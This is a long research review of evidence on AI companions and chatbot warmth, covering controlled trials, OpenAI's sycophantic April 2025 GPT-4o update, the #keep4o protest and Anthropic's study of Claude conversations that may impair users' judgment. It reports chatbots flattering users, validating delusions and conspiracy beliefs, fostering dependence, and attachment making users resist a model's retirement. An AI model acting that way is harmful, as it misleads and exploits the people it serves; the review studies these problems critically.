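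In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomised which of five versions each person used, whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

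The researchers measured liking by having participants rate the chatbot after each conversation. They measured wanting by asking each week how sad participants felt that the week's conversations were over, and by asking at the end whether they would seek AI companionship in future. The table compares the warm versions (positive $\lambda$) with the cold ones (negative $\lambda$), in points out of 100.

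| Measure | Average difference, warm minus cold | How the difference changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Stayed about the same |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Grew |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

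Liking and wanting diverged only slightly. Ratings of how engaging the warm versions were fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, but participants still found them more engaging than the cold versions at the end. Sadness rose with every version, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the rise may partly reflect the end of something they enjoyed. The additional rise with warmer versions was only just statistically significant.

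Participants felt less understood over the month with all versions, and the decline was faster with the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues argue that this differs from a good friendship, where excitement may also fade and attachment grow, but people come to feel better understood.

The researchers also wanted a measure that did not rely on self-report, so they let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent did, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left. People in the month-long trial were twice as likely to say goodbye as those in the single-session trial, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. On average, the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest. The goodbyes are therefore better evidence that attachment grows with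 exposure than that warmth causes it.

Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. The most common pattern, in 45.2%, was a rise in both. Another 23.0% came to want the chatbot more but like it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency formation. This figure is not an estimate of how many became dependent, because everyone had to fall into one of four patterns and random fluctuations in answers would put some participants into each.

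The difference between the assigned groups is more informative, because such fluctuations affect both groups. Talking to a warm version instead of a cold one increased the share of people who showed the pattern by about 4 percentage points, or one more person in every 23. The combination of a warm version and personal conversations increased it by about 9 points, or one more person in every 11.

The warm versions did not improve well-being over the month. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.05. On loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04, with a range of −0.02 to 0.10. These narrow ranges rule out all but a very small average effect of warmth over a month. The warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points out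 of 100, but this benefit also declined over the month.

Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. The personal group's emotional health was no worse than that of people who had only one session, while the policy group's was better. The personal conversations may therefore have done no harm but taken up time that people could have spent on something better. This is tentative because participants were not randomly assigned to have one session or twenty.

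At the end, 93.2% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, probably in part because of the pay and the novelty. But a company with only this figure would have had no reason to suspect that the warm versions had not improved people's well-being.

People found the moderately warm version, at $\lambda = 0.5$, the most engaging, and it also produced the most attachment and the most demand for future companionship. The warmest version put people off. A company that adjusted its chatbot's warmth to get the best ratings would therefore end up near the setting that creates the most attachment, even without intending to. On the same scale, the researchers put the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28. Training data could also mislead such a company, because they mostly come from single conversations, and the advantage of the warm versions was almost three times as large in the first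 session as in the twentieth.

The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Over a slightly wider range of doses, from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%, so participants may have been responding partly to agreement. That could matter for well-being, since *Tailored to you* (2026) cites newer trials in which repeated exposure to sycophantic AI affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

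### Following a chatbot's advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who act on a chatbot's advice benefit from it, as a company might reasonably assume. Each of the 2,302 UK adults in the study had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot's instructions differed between these groups. A ninth group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

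Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% had followed it. Yet right after the conversation, the problem group's combined well-being score was slightly lower than the hobby group's, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference.

People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and their well-being had improved more. People who followed suggestions about their hobbies showed the same pattern. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or those who were ready to change something would have felt better anyway. A company that surveyed only its own advice-seekers would not have this comparison and would probably credit the advice.

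Between 6% and 8% of participants moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety. The rate was much the same among people in the control group, who had talked about hobbies, which is a reason for caution about blaming the chatbot.

The trial found that discussing a problem with an AI did no more good than discussing a hobby with one. Since everyone talked to an AI, this does not show that such conversations are useless. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out harmful replies, although the model produced few of them. Participants whose chatbot had information about them followed its advice slightly more often than those who got impersonal advice (77.7% against 73.6%). They also felt slightly better at the follow-up, but no better than the hobby group. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations was neither more likeable nor better for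 well-being.

### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence in favour of AI companions is still the finding that they relieve loneliness about as well as a human stranger does. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to groups and measured their loneliness just before and after the session. The groups included one that did nothing and one that talked to the chatbot believing it was human.

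In a further experiment, the researchers examined why the companion relieved loneliness. They compared a companion that expressed empathy with an assistant that did not and a simpler chatbot that could do only a few tasks. Competent conversation explained part of the relief, but feeling heard explained more. The researchers also repeated the main test and asked about loneliness only afterwards, to check that asking beforehand had not shaped the answers. The effect remained.

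Participants also expected less relief than they got. So people can underrate a companion's benefits as well as overrate them, and someone who has never tried one may be a poor judge of whether it would help.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a less favourable result from a two-week preregistered trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day, they texted a chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Sam listened, validated feelings and checked in on them. According to UBC's account of the trial, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, though students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing.

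Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of expressed empathy can't explain the difference. But students were more likely to return support to a person, and Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. De Freitas notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The human pairs had also met, and a fellow student can introduce someone to other friends. A chatbot can't do that even with a perfect memory, so this last advantage is a benefit of human contact and hardly a flaw in the trial.

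Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing New York Times word games, and 155 finished. Interim results were neutral to positive, but the final results showed no overall social effect. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

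With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from Replika. Its null result is therefore much weaker evidence of no effect than the null result in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

The most useful finding for interpreting satisfaction data comes from within the Replika group. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day, but they did not score detectably higher on a separate 18-question scale of social health. They may have noticed a real benefit that the scale did not detect, or people who liked Replika may have credited it for friendships that were already fine.

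A six-week trial that De Freitas co-authored and describes in his review had more encouraging results, and is the clearest sign that a companion's benefits can last longer than an evening. Students who received a wellness-oriented companion reported less loneliness, better general well-being and a stronger connection to their university than students who did not.

### Whether people carried on afterwards

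Two of these trials checked what people did once they were no longer paid or reminded to take part. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 62% of follow-up respondents who had played word games said they had continued after the trial ended, compared with 22% of those who had talked to Replika. At the time of the follow-up, 40% were still playing and 9% were still talking to Replika.

This counts against the idea that companion apps are habit-forming for anyone who tries them. Guingrich and Graziano take it as evidence that the chatbot was less habit-forming than the games. But the games are a demanding comparison because a new puzzle every day gives players a reason to return. The higher retention did not come with better social health.

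In the student trial, those who had texted a person were most likely to continue, followed by those who had texted Sam and then those who had kept a journal. Only texting a person had reduced loneliness. The better mood may explain why more students continued with Sam than with the journal. Retention can therefore reflect a real benefit but be weak evidence of the one that a company advertises.

Kirk and colleagues asked about future intentions but did not report whether people acted on them. The low figure for Replika is a reason for caution, because it is easier to say one might seek a companion than to open the app every day.

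### Length of use and what the chatbot replaced

The results look contradictory until one considers how long people used the chatbot and what the other group was doing.

| Comparison | Length | Loneliness or well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A companion or YouTube videos | One session | Companion users less lonely straight afterwards |
| Advice on a problem or a chat about hobbies, both with a chatbot | One session | No difference two to three weeks later |
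| A supportive chatbot or a journal | Two weeks | Better mood with the chatbot, no difference in loneliness |
| A supportive chatbot or a fellow student | Two weeks | Only those texting a student became less lonely |
| Replika or word games | Three weeks | No significant difference |
| A warm or a cold chatbot | Four weeks | Better mood with the warm one, no difference in well-being |
| A wellness companion or no app | Six weeks | Companion users less lonely and better off |

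Companions improve how people feel during a conversation and shortly after it, but this effect seldom appears weeks later on questionnaires about life in general. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better when asked right after an interaction, so the two kinds of result don't conflict. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat would measure the benefit when it is largest.

The six-week trial doesn't fit this pattern, possibly because of its comparison group. Students who get a new app may feel better partly because they expect to, or because they are doing something about their well-being every day. A comparison with word games or a journal removes much of that advantage. But the app may also have been better than the others, since its makers designed it for wellness. A trial of the same app against another daily activity could show which explanation is right.

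### Volunteers and people who seek out a companion

Most of these participants were paid volunteers who used the chatbot that researchers gave them. Guingrich and Graziano paid participants $110 for completing their trial, plus up to $10 a week for regular use, and warned those who used the chatbot on fewer than four days a week that they might have to leave. Under such conditions, the number of days someone opens the app is weak evidence of how much they want to use it.

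Someone who installs Replika after a breakup has chosen the app, designed its character and come with a need. It may comfort her more than it would a trial volunteer, and she may also be more likely to become dependent on it. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but ten minutes a day is much less than the hours some app users spend.

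Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 more vulnerable people in the Replika group, who had more mental health problems, more loneliness and lower self-esteem, with 47 others in the group. The vulnerable people did not report larger effects on their relationships. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were small and none of these people had sought out a companion. The student trial may also underestimate the benefits of chatbots, because new students have many potential friends around them. Elizabeth Dunn, its senior author, thinks companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as older adults.

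Researchers also have ethical reasons to avoid studying the people at greatest risk. Luettgau and colleagues deliberately studied a single conversation in the general population instead of intensive use or use in a crisis. The averages are therefore weak evidence about people who would never have entered such a trial.

A trial could instead recruit people who already use a companion app and pay a randomly chosen half to stop for several months. The results from the first weeks would partly reflect distress at losing the companion, which Replika users described after the 2023 update. Researchers would have to wait for that distress to fade before telling whether people were better off with or without the app.

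## GPT-4o: released on good ratings and defended by attached users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, and OpenAI used ratings to help choose which version hundreds of millions of people would talk to. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that test users had liked, then reversed it within days because the model flattered people. When the company removed GPT-4o altogether that August, users who had grown attached to it protested, and OpenAI brought it back for a time.

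### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of the mistake, explains that the company trains updates on several reward signals, some for correctness or safety and others for whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, asks experts on its staff to chat with the model, and A/B tests it on a small number of users. The A/B tests compare thumbs ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The April update did well on the automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it launched the update because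 of the positive signals from users.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about the events themselves. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how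 much that data contributed. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, training on ratings alone produced harmful agreement, which makes OpenAI's explanation plausible.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. That rule could have stopped the April update. The company also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks and announce even subtle changes. Its proposed early testing phase for users who opt in would have a selection effect, because people who volunteer to try a new ChatGPT are probably among its keenest users.

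### The version that brought people back

OpenAI's account mentions "usage patterns" only in passing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those. The winning version was called HH internally. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

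Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too quick to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the warning the newspaper describes was much more specific than a feeling that something was off.

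The A/B testers had liked HH, but ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it immediately. Compliments may be pleasant in one reply but tiresome after a weekend, or the people who complain in public may differ from the average tester. Either way, users noticed the flattery because it was so crude, and their complaints helped OpenAI correct it. The milder flattery of an earlier update lasted longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a March version with gains in maths, science and coding that it wanted to keep. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

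An early warning had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are not enough to establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis. But some of the people affected used it for many hours a day, so they would have ranked among OpenAI's most satisfied customers if satisfaction were measured by retention.

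User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before April. According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a press report, OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but engagement rose sharply. In a passage reposted by Low (2025), someone who worked on the model describes the rise in daily users as a "'wow' bump". Users may still have benefited, since a science test cannot measure whether a model is good to talk to, but OpenAI had little evidence of a benefit apart from the users' own reactions.

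### How A/B tests select for retention

OpenAI did not set out to make a sycophantic model, but A/B testing can favour one anyway. Every update changes many aspects of a model's behaviour, so engineers who improve its coding may also make it slightly more agreeable, or more likely to end a reply with a question. If a company releases only the versions that raise retention, it keeps whichever side effects bring people back, and over many releases this works like natural selection.

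A simple model shows when the effect is large. Suppose that each version changes retention by $R = H + P$, where $H$ is the part due to greater usefulness and $P$ is the part due to anything else that draws people back, such as flattery. The company tests several versions and releases the one with the highest $R$. If $H$ and $P$ vary independently and follow normal distributions with mean zero, and the test measures $R$ accurately, the expected value of $P$ in the released version is

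$$E[P] = i \cdot \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_P^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_P$ are the standard deviations of the two parts, and $i$ depends on the number of versions. For five versions it is about 1.16. If the versions differ as much in flattery as in usefulness, each release raises $P$ by about 0.8 of its standard deviation. If they differ only a tenth as much in flattery as in usefulness, the rise is about 0.12 of a standard deviation, and the company is mostly selecting for usefulness. Training on thumbs-up data probably makes the versions differ more in flattery, which would make the A/B test select for it more strongly.

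However, A/B testing alone probably did much less to shape GPT-4o than the reward signals did, because choosing one of five versions conveys at most about 2.3 bits of information, whereas training can draw on millions of individual ratings. In April, the A/B test favoured a version that training had already made sycophantic, so it failed as a safeguard. A company can also overrule the result, as OpenAI has since promised to do. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Using return visits this way is reasonable if $P$ is small.

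OpenAI sometimes sought growth in use deliberately. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Removal, restoration and retirement

That safer version was GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Within days, after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI restored the model for paying users.

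The restored service differed slightly from the old one, because ChatGPT could now switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Turley confirmed this in late September. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in about two weeks, and on 13 February it permanently removed the model from ChatGPT.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. The New York Times refers to hundreds of millions a day, so the true number may be several times higher. The percentage also understates demand, because most users had no paid subscription and could not have chosen GPT-4o, and those who wanted it for emotional conversations had less reason to select it once ChatGPT could switch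 them to another model. Still, the figure suggests that most people had switched to other models without much difficulty.

### Why people wanted it back

The protest in August was partly about work. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Another had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

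Posts that mentioned losing a choice were more likely to claim that OpenAI had violated users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. The data support this only weakly, because a complaint about lost choice is already close to a claim about rights, and because all the posts came from just 381 accounts.

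Wu covers a longer period and more languages, using 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes, and a post could be counted in two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
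| Conversational style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public interest and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o. Selecting posts by hashtag also favors people who wanted GPT-4o back, and they posted almost ten times each on average. The table therefore describes the campaign's arguments and is weak evidence about ChatGPT users as a whole.

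*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief driven by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Neither set of posts supports such a sharp distinction. Someone who finds the new model worse at conversation is assessing a capability, and may also be grieving.

The attached users have their own Reddit forum, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied its 1,506 top-ranked posts when the forum had over 27,000 members. Of these posts, 36.7% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Replika users have their own forums, which explains some of the gap. The relationship began unintentionally in 10.2% of posts, often during practical work, and deliberately in 6.5%.

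About a quarter of the posts (25.4%) described a clear net benefit to the writer's life, and 3.0% described net harm. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2% of posts, emotional dependence in 9.5%, avoidance of relationships with people in 4.3%, and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%. These figures are a poor guide to how often companions help or harm people, because top-ranked posts are those that other members liked, and the forum exists to support such relationships. People harmed by a companion would also have little reason to stay. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used Claude to classify the posts, and a check with a second model produced only moderate agreement.

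Nearly 17% of the discussion concerned model updates and loss. One member said the week without GPT-4o felt like "my heart was ripped from my chest". Another had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access. Replika users had described similar grief after the 2023 update, but the GPT-4o users had bonded with a general assistant.

### How much weight the protest deserves

The users who defended GPT-4o are adults, many of them paying customers, who had spent months or years learning to work or talk with it. They say that it helped them, that its replacements did not do the same job, and that OpenAI took it away without asking. Their case doesn't require anyone to believe that GPT-4o was a person. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, who has borderline personality disorder, wrote that human conversation was exhausting because they were constantly watching for insults, while talking to the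 companion was restful and left them more energy for human friends. The average results of trials don't show that this person is wrong. Lai adds that a company that cultivates a companion-like persona takes on a duty to end the relationship with care.

Some researchers draw the opposite lesson. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a warning that tuning a model for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an early study of the reaction, considers why companies may keep such systems running longer than is technically optimal. The concern is reasonable, since OpenAI did reverse its decision to retire GPT-4o. But attachment alone shouldn't disqualify a complaint, because a company could then ignore any criticism from the people who know its product best.

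As with Replika's update, users' distress was a good reason to help existing users but much weaker evidence that the old version had been good for them. It was even weaker evidence that GPT-4o's manner would suit everyone else. Preference training had helped make the model likeable, so users' affection for it was partly a result of the training method being judged.

OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o and says that feedback from a subset of paying users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The controls give users more choice, as the protesters demanded. A change to the default personality is harder to justify on this evidence, because it also affects people who never asked for a warmer chatbot, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues warmth increased attachment without improving well-being.

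### OpenAI's measures of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI is looking for attachment that comes at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations, so the estimate leaves out people who are fond of ChatGPT and otherwise fine.

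OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such figures substantially. If a detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms. It could also miss many real cases, because people can depend on a chatbot without writing anything that shows it. The estimate dates from after GPT-5 replaced the more agreeable GPT-4o as the default, so it does not show how common attachment was before the change.

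At the same time, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. The test checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. For instance, when a user says they prefer talking to AI, the model should encourage contact with people and avoid presenting itself as a substitute. In more than 1,000 test conversations, the October version of GPT-5 complied 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so the scores do not measure compliance in ordinary use. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the October version than from GPT-4o, although clinicians judging such replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

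By August 2026, OpenAI was also simulating long conversations in which a difficult user responds to what the model says. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that month's models, gives the share of replies that complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance.

| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original release | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% |
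| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% |

The share of replies that broke the policy rose from 1.1% for the June update to 3.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant, and it saw no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users. The scores have moved up and down since GPT-5.3. GPT-6 Astra, the first GPT-6 model, did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all the safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and better on emotional reliance among users under 18.

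All of these tests score what the model writes. A user could still become dependent on a chatbot whose every reply passes, simply because it is patient and always available. In their trial, OpenAI and MIT asked users directly about dependence. OpenAI could ask a sample of its users the same questions before and after each change of default model.

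## Claude: how users rated conversations that could impair their judgment

OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance score a chatbot's replies but do not measure what users think of them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, can compare an assessment of a conversation with the user's rating, because pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down also shares the conversation with the company. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, found that users rated conversations in which Claude might impair their judgment more highly, on average, than other conversations.

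### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

The researchers looked for three kinds of harm, which they call disempowerment. A user may come to believe something false, make value judgments that are not really her own, or act against her own values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead her about her suitability for other work, or lead her to put salary above the creative work she cares about. It might also write a cover letter that misses her real reasons for applying, and she might send it unchanged.

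A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they do next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured a conversation's potential to impair the user's judgment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
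| Value judgments | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user regularly leaves significant decisions to Claude | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The rating for beliefs depends mainly on what Claude writes, while the other two ratings depend largely on how much the user delegates. Delegating can be sensible, so a flagged conversation is not necessarily harmful. For example, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to her landlord, likes the result and sends it may have lost nothing.

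The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", conditions they expected to make harm more likely. They found severe cases of users treating Claude as an authority above their own judgment in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200, dependence on it to get through the day in 1 in 2,500, and vulnerability because of a crisis or upheaval in 1 in 300. In severe attachment, the user's sense of identity had become bound up with Claude. Moderate attachment, in which Claude had started to replace human relationships, occurred in roughly another 1 in 500 conversations. Attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner.

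All these frequencies come from about 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations on Claude.ai during one week of December 2025. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential for at least moderate harm, the highest share of any topic, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 conversations, which users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so the researchers could also use them to study change over time. But users chose which conversations to rate, so this set can't show how common the problems are.

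### How users rated the flagged conversations

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of rated conversations. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. Because the overall rate was already high, the difference could be at most about 20 percentage points. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it is not simply the result of people rating personal conversations more generously than help with code.

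Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs in the text that the harm had actually happened.

| What was distorted | Ratings where there was potential for harm | Ratings where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Signs of distorted actions typically appeared after a user had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted. Users then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition (the researchers paraphrased these remarks to protect privacy). Users with distorted beliefs had adopted conspiracy theories or become convinced that they were under surveillance, and most still held these beliefs. Some had ended relationships or confronted people as a result.

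The Claude data are the most direct evidence available on whether harmed users notice the harm, because the ratings and the signs of harm come from the same conversations. Chai's logs and the Stanford surveys of Character.AI users did not pair the two. The Claude data suggest that ratings fall when people recognise that something has gone wrong. When the harm is a false belief, ratings stay high, presumably because someone who recognised the belief as false would no longer hold it.

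However, the contrast partly results from how the researchers defined actual harm. Conversations counted as distorting values or actions only if the user expressed regret, resentment or something similar, and users who have just said such things are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. False beliefs counted even if the user expressed no regret. One sign of them was a user thanking Claude for opening her eyes, and grateful users are likely to leave good ratings.

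The result for value judgments is especially uncertain. The researchers found no real example of actual harm to value judgments on which to test their classifier, and it detected no cases among the 1.5 million conversations from December. In the same conversations, the classifiers detected signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% (about 720) and of actions in 0.018% (about 270).

The analysis covered each conversation only up to the reply that the user rated. If someone gave Claude's draft a thumbs-up on Monday, sent it, and regretted it on Thursday, the data would show only the thumbs-up. The low ratings come from people who returned to the same conversation, complained and then rated a reply. Many others who came to regret Claude's advice probably never did so.

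### Applying the result to attached users

Sharma and colleagues did not break down the ratings by whether users were attached to Claude. Their finding covers all users in flagged conversations, most of whom were probably not attached, so applying it to attached users is an inference.

Some evidence supports that inference. Conversations with stronger signs of attachment were more likely to have potential for harm. Among conversations with such potential, attachment and treating Claude as an authority were most strongly linked to signs of actual harm. But the same AI model judged both attachment and harm from the same text, and a long, intimate conversation gives it more opportunities to find signs of each. These links also don't show what ratings attached users give conversations that have harmed them.

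Anthropic could probably answer this from data it already has. If attachment is as common in the rated conversations as it was in December, about 1,500 of them involve at least moderate attachment. That would be enough to estimate these users' thumbs-up rate to within about two percentage points, and to see whether the rate falls when they express regret.

### Other explanations for the high ratings

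The selection effect applies here too, and Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Users also rate a single reply, while the researchers classified the whole conversation up to that point. A positive rating might therefore be for a good recipe that Claude gave an hour after agreeing that the user's neighbours were spying on her.

Some of the difference may be due to when the conversations took place. The thumbs-up rate for all rated conversations rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period, so they come disproportionately from months with higher ratings overall. The published comparison does not adjust for this, though timing would add only about 3 points to the flagged conversations' thumbs-up rate even if all of them dated from June 2025 or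 later.

A second piece of evidence has the same problem. In subjects such as mental health and personal relationships, the rate of flagged conversations was higher in months when the subject made up a larger share of ratings, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.83. Sharma and colleagues say this is consistent with users preferring such conversations but could have other causes. Any two things that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated.

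The classification is also imperfect. On a test set of 50 conversations, the AI model matched a human's severity rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Only moderate and severe cases count as flagged, so confusing mild with moderate changes whether a conversation is flagged. In the comments on *disempowerment patterns in real world ai usage*, a LessWrong forum post about the study, one reader objected that severe cases are so rare that false alarms could outnumber them.

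That objection is serious for the estimates of how common harm is, but less so for the ratings. If the model flagged ordinary conversations at random, their average ratings would shrink any difference between the flagged group and the rest rather than create one. Errors that depended on the user's mood would be worse, because if the model misclassified warm, appreciative conversations as sycophantic, the flagged group would have high ratings and no unusual harm.

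The most important limitation is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who ask Claude whether their partner is a narcissist may give high ratings whatever it answers. They may also value a clear reply, and be just as pleased with one that disagrees with them.
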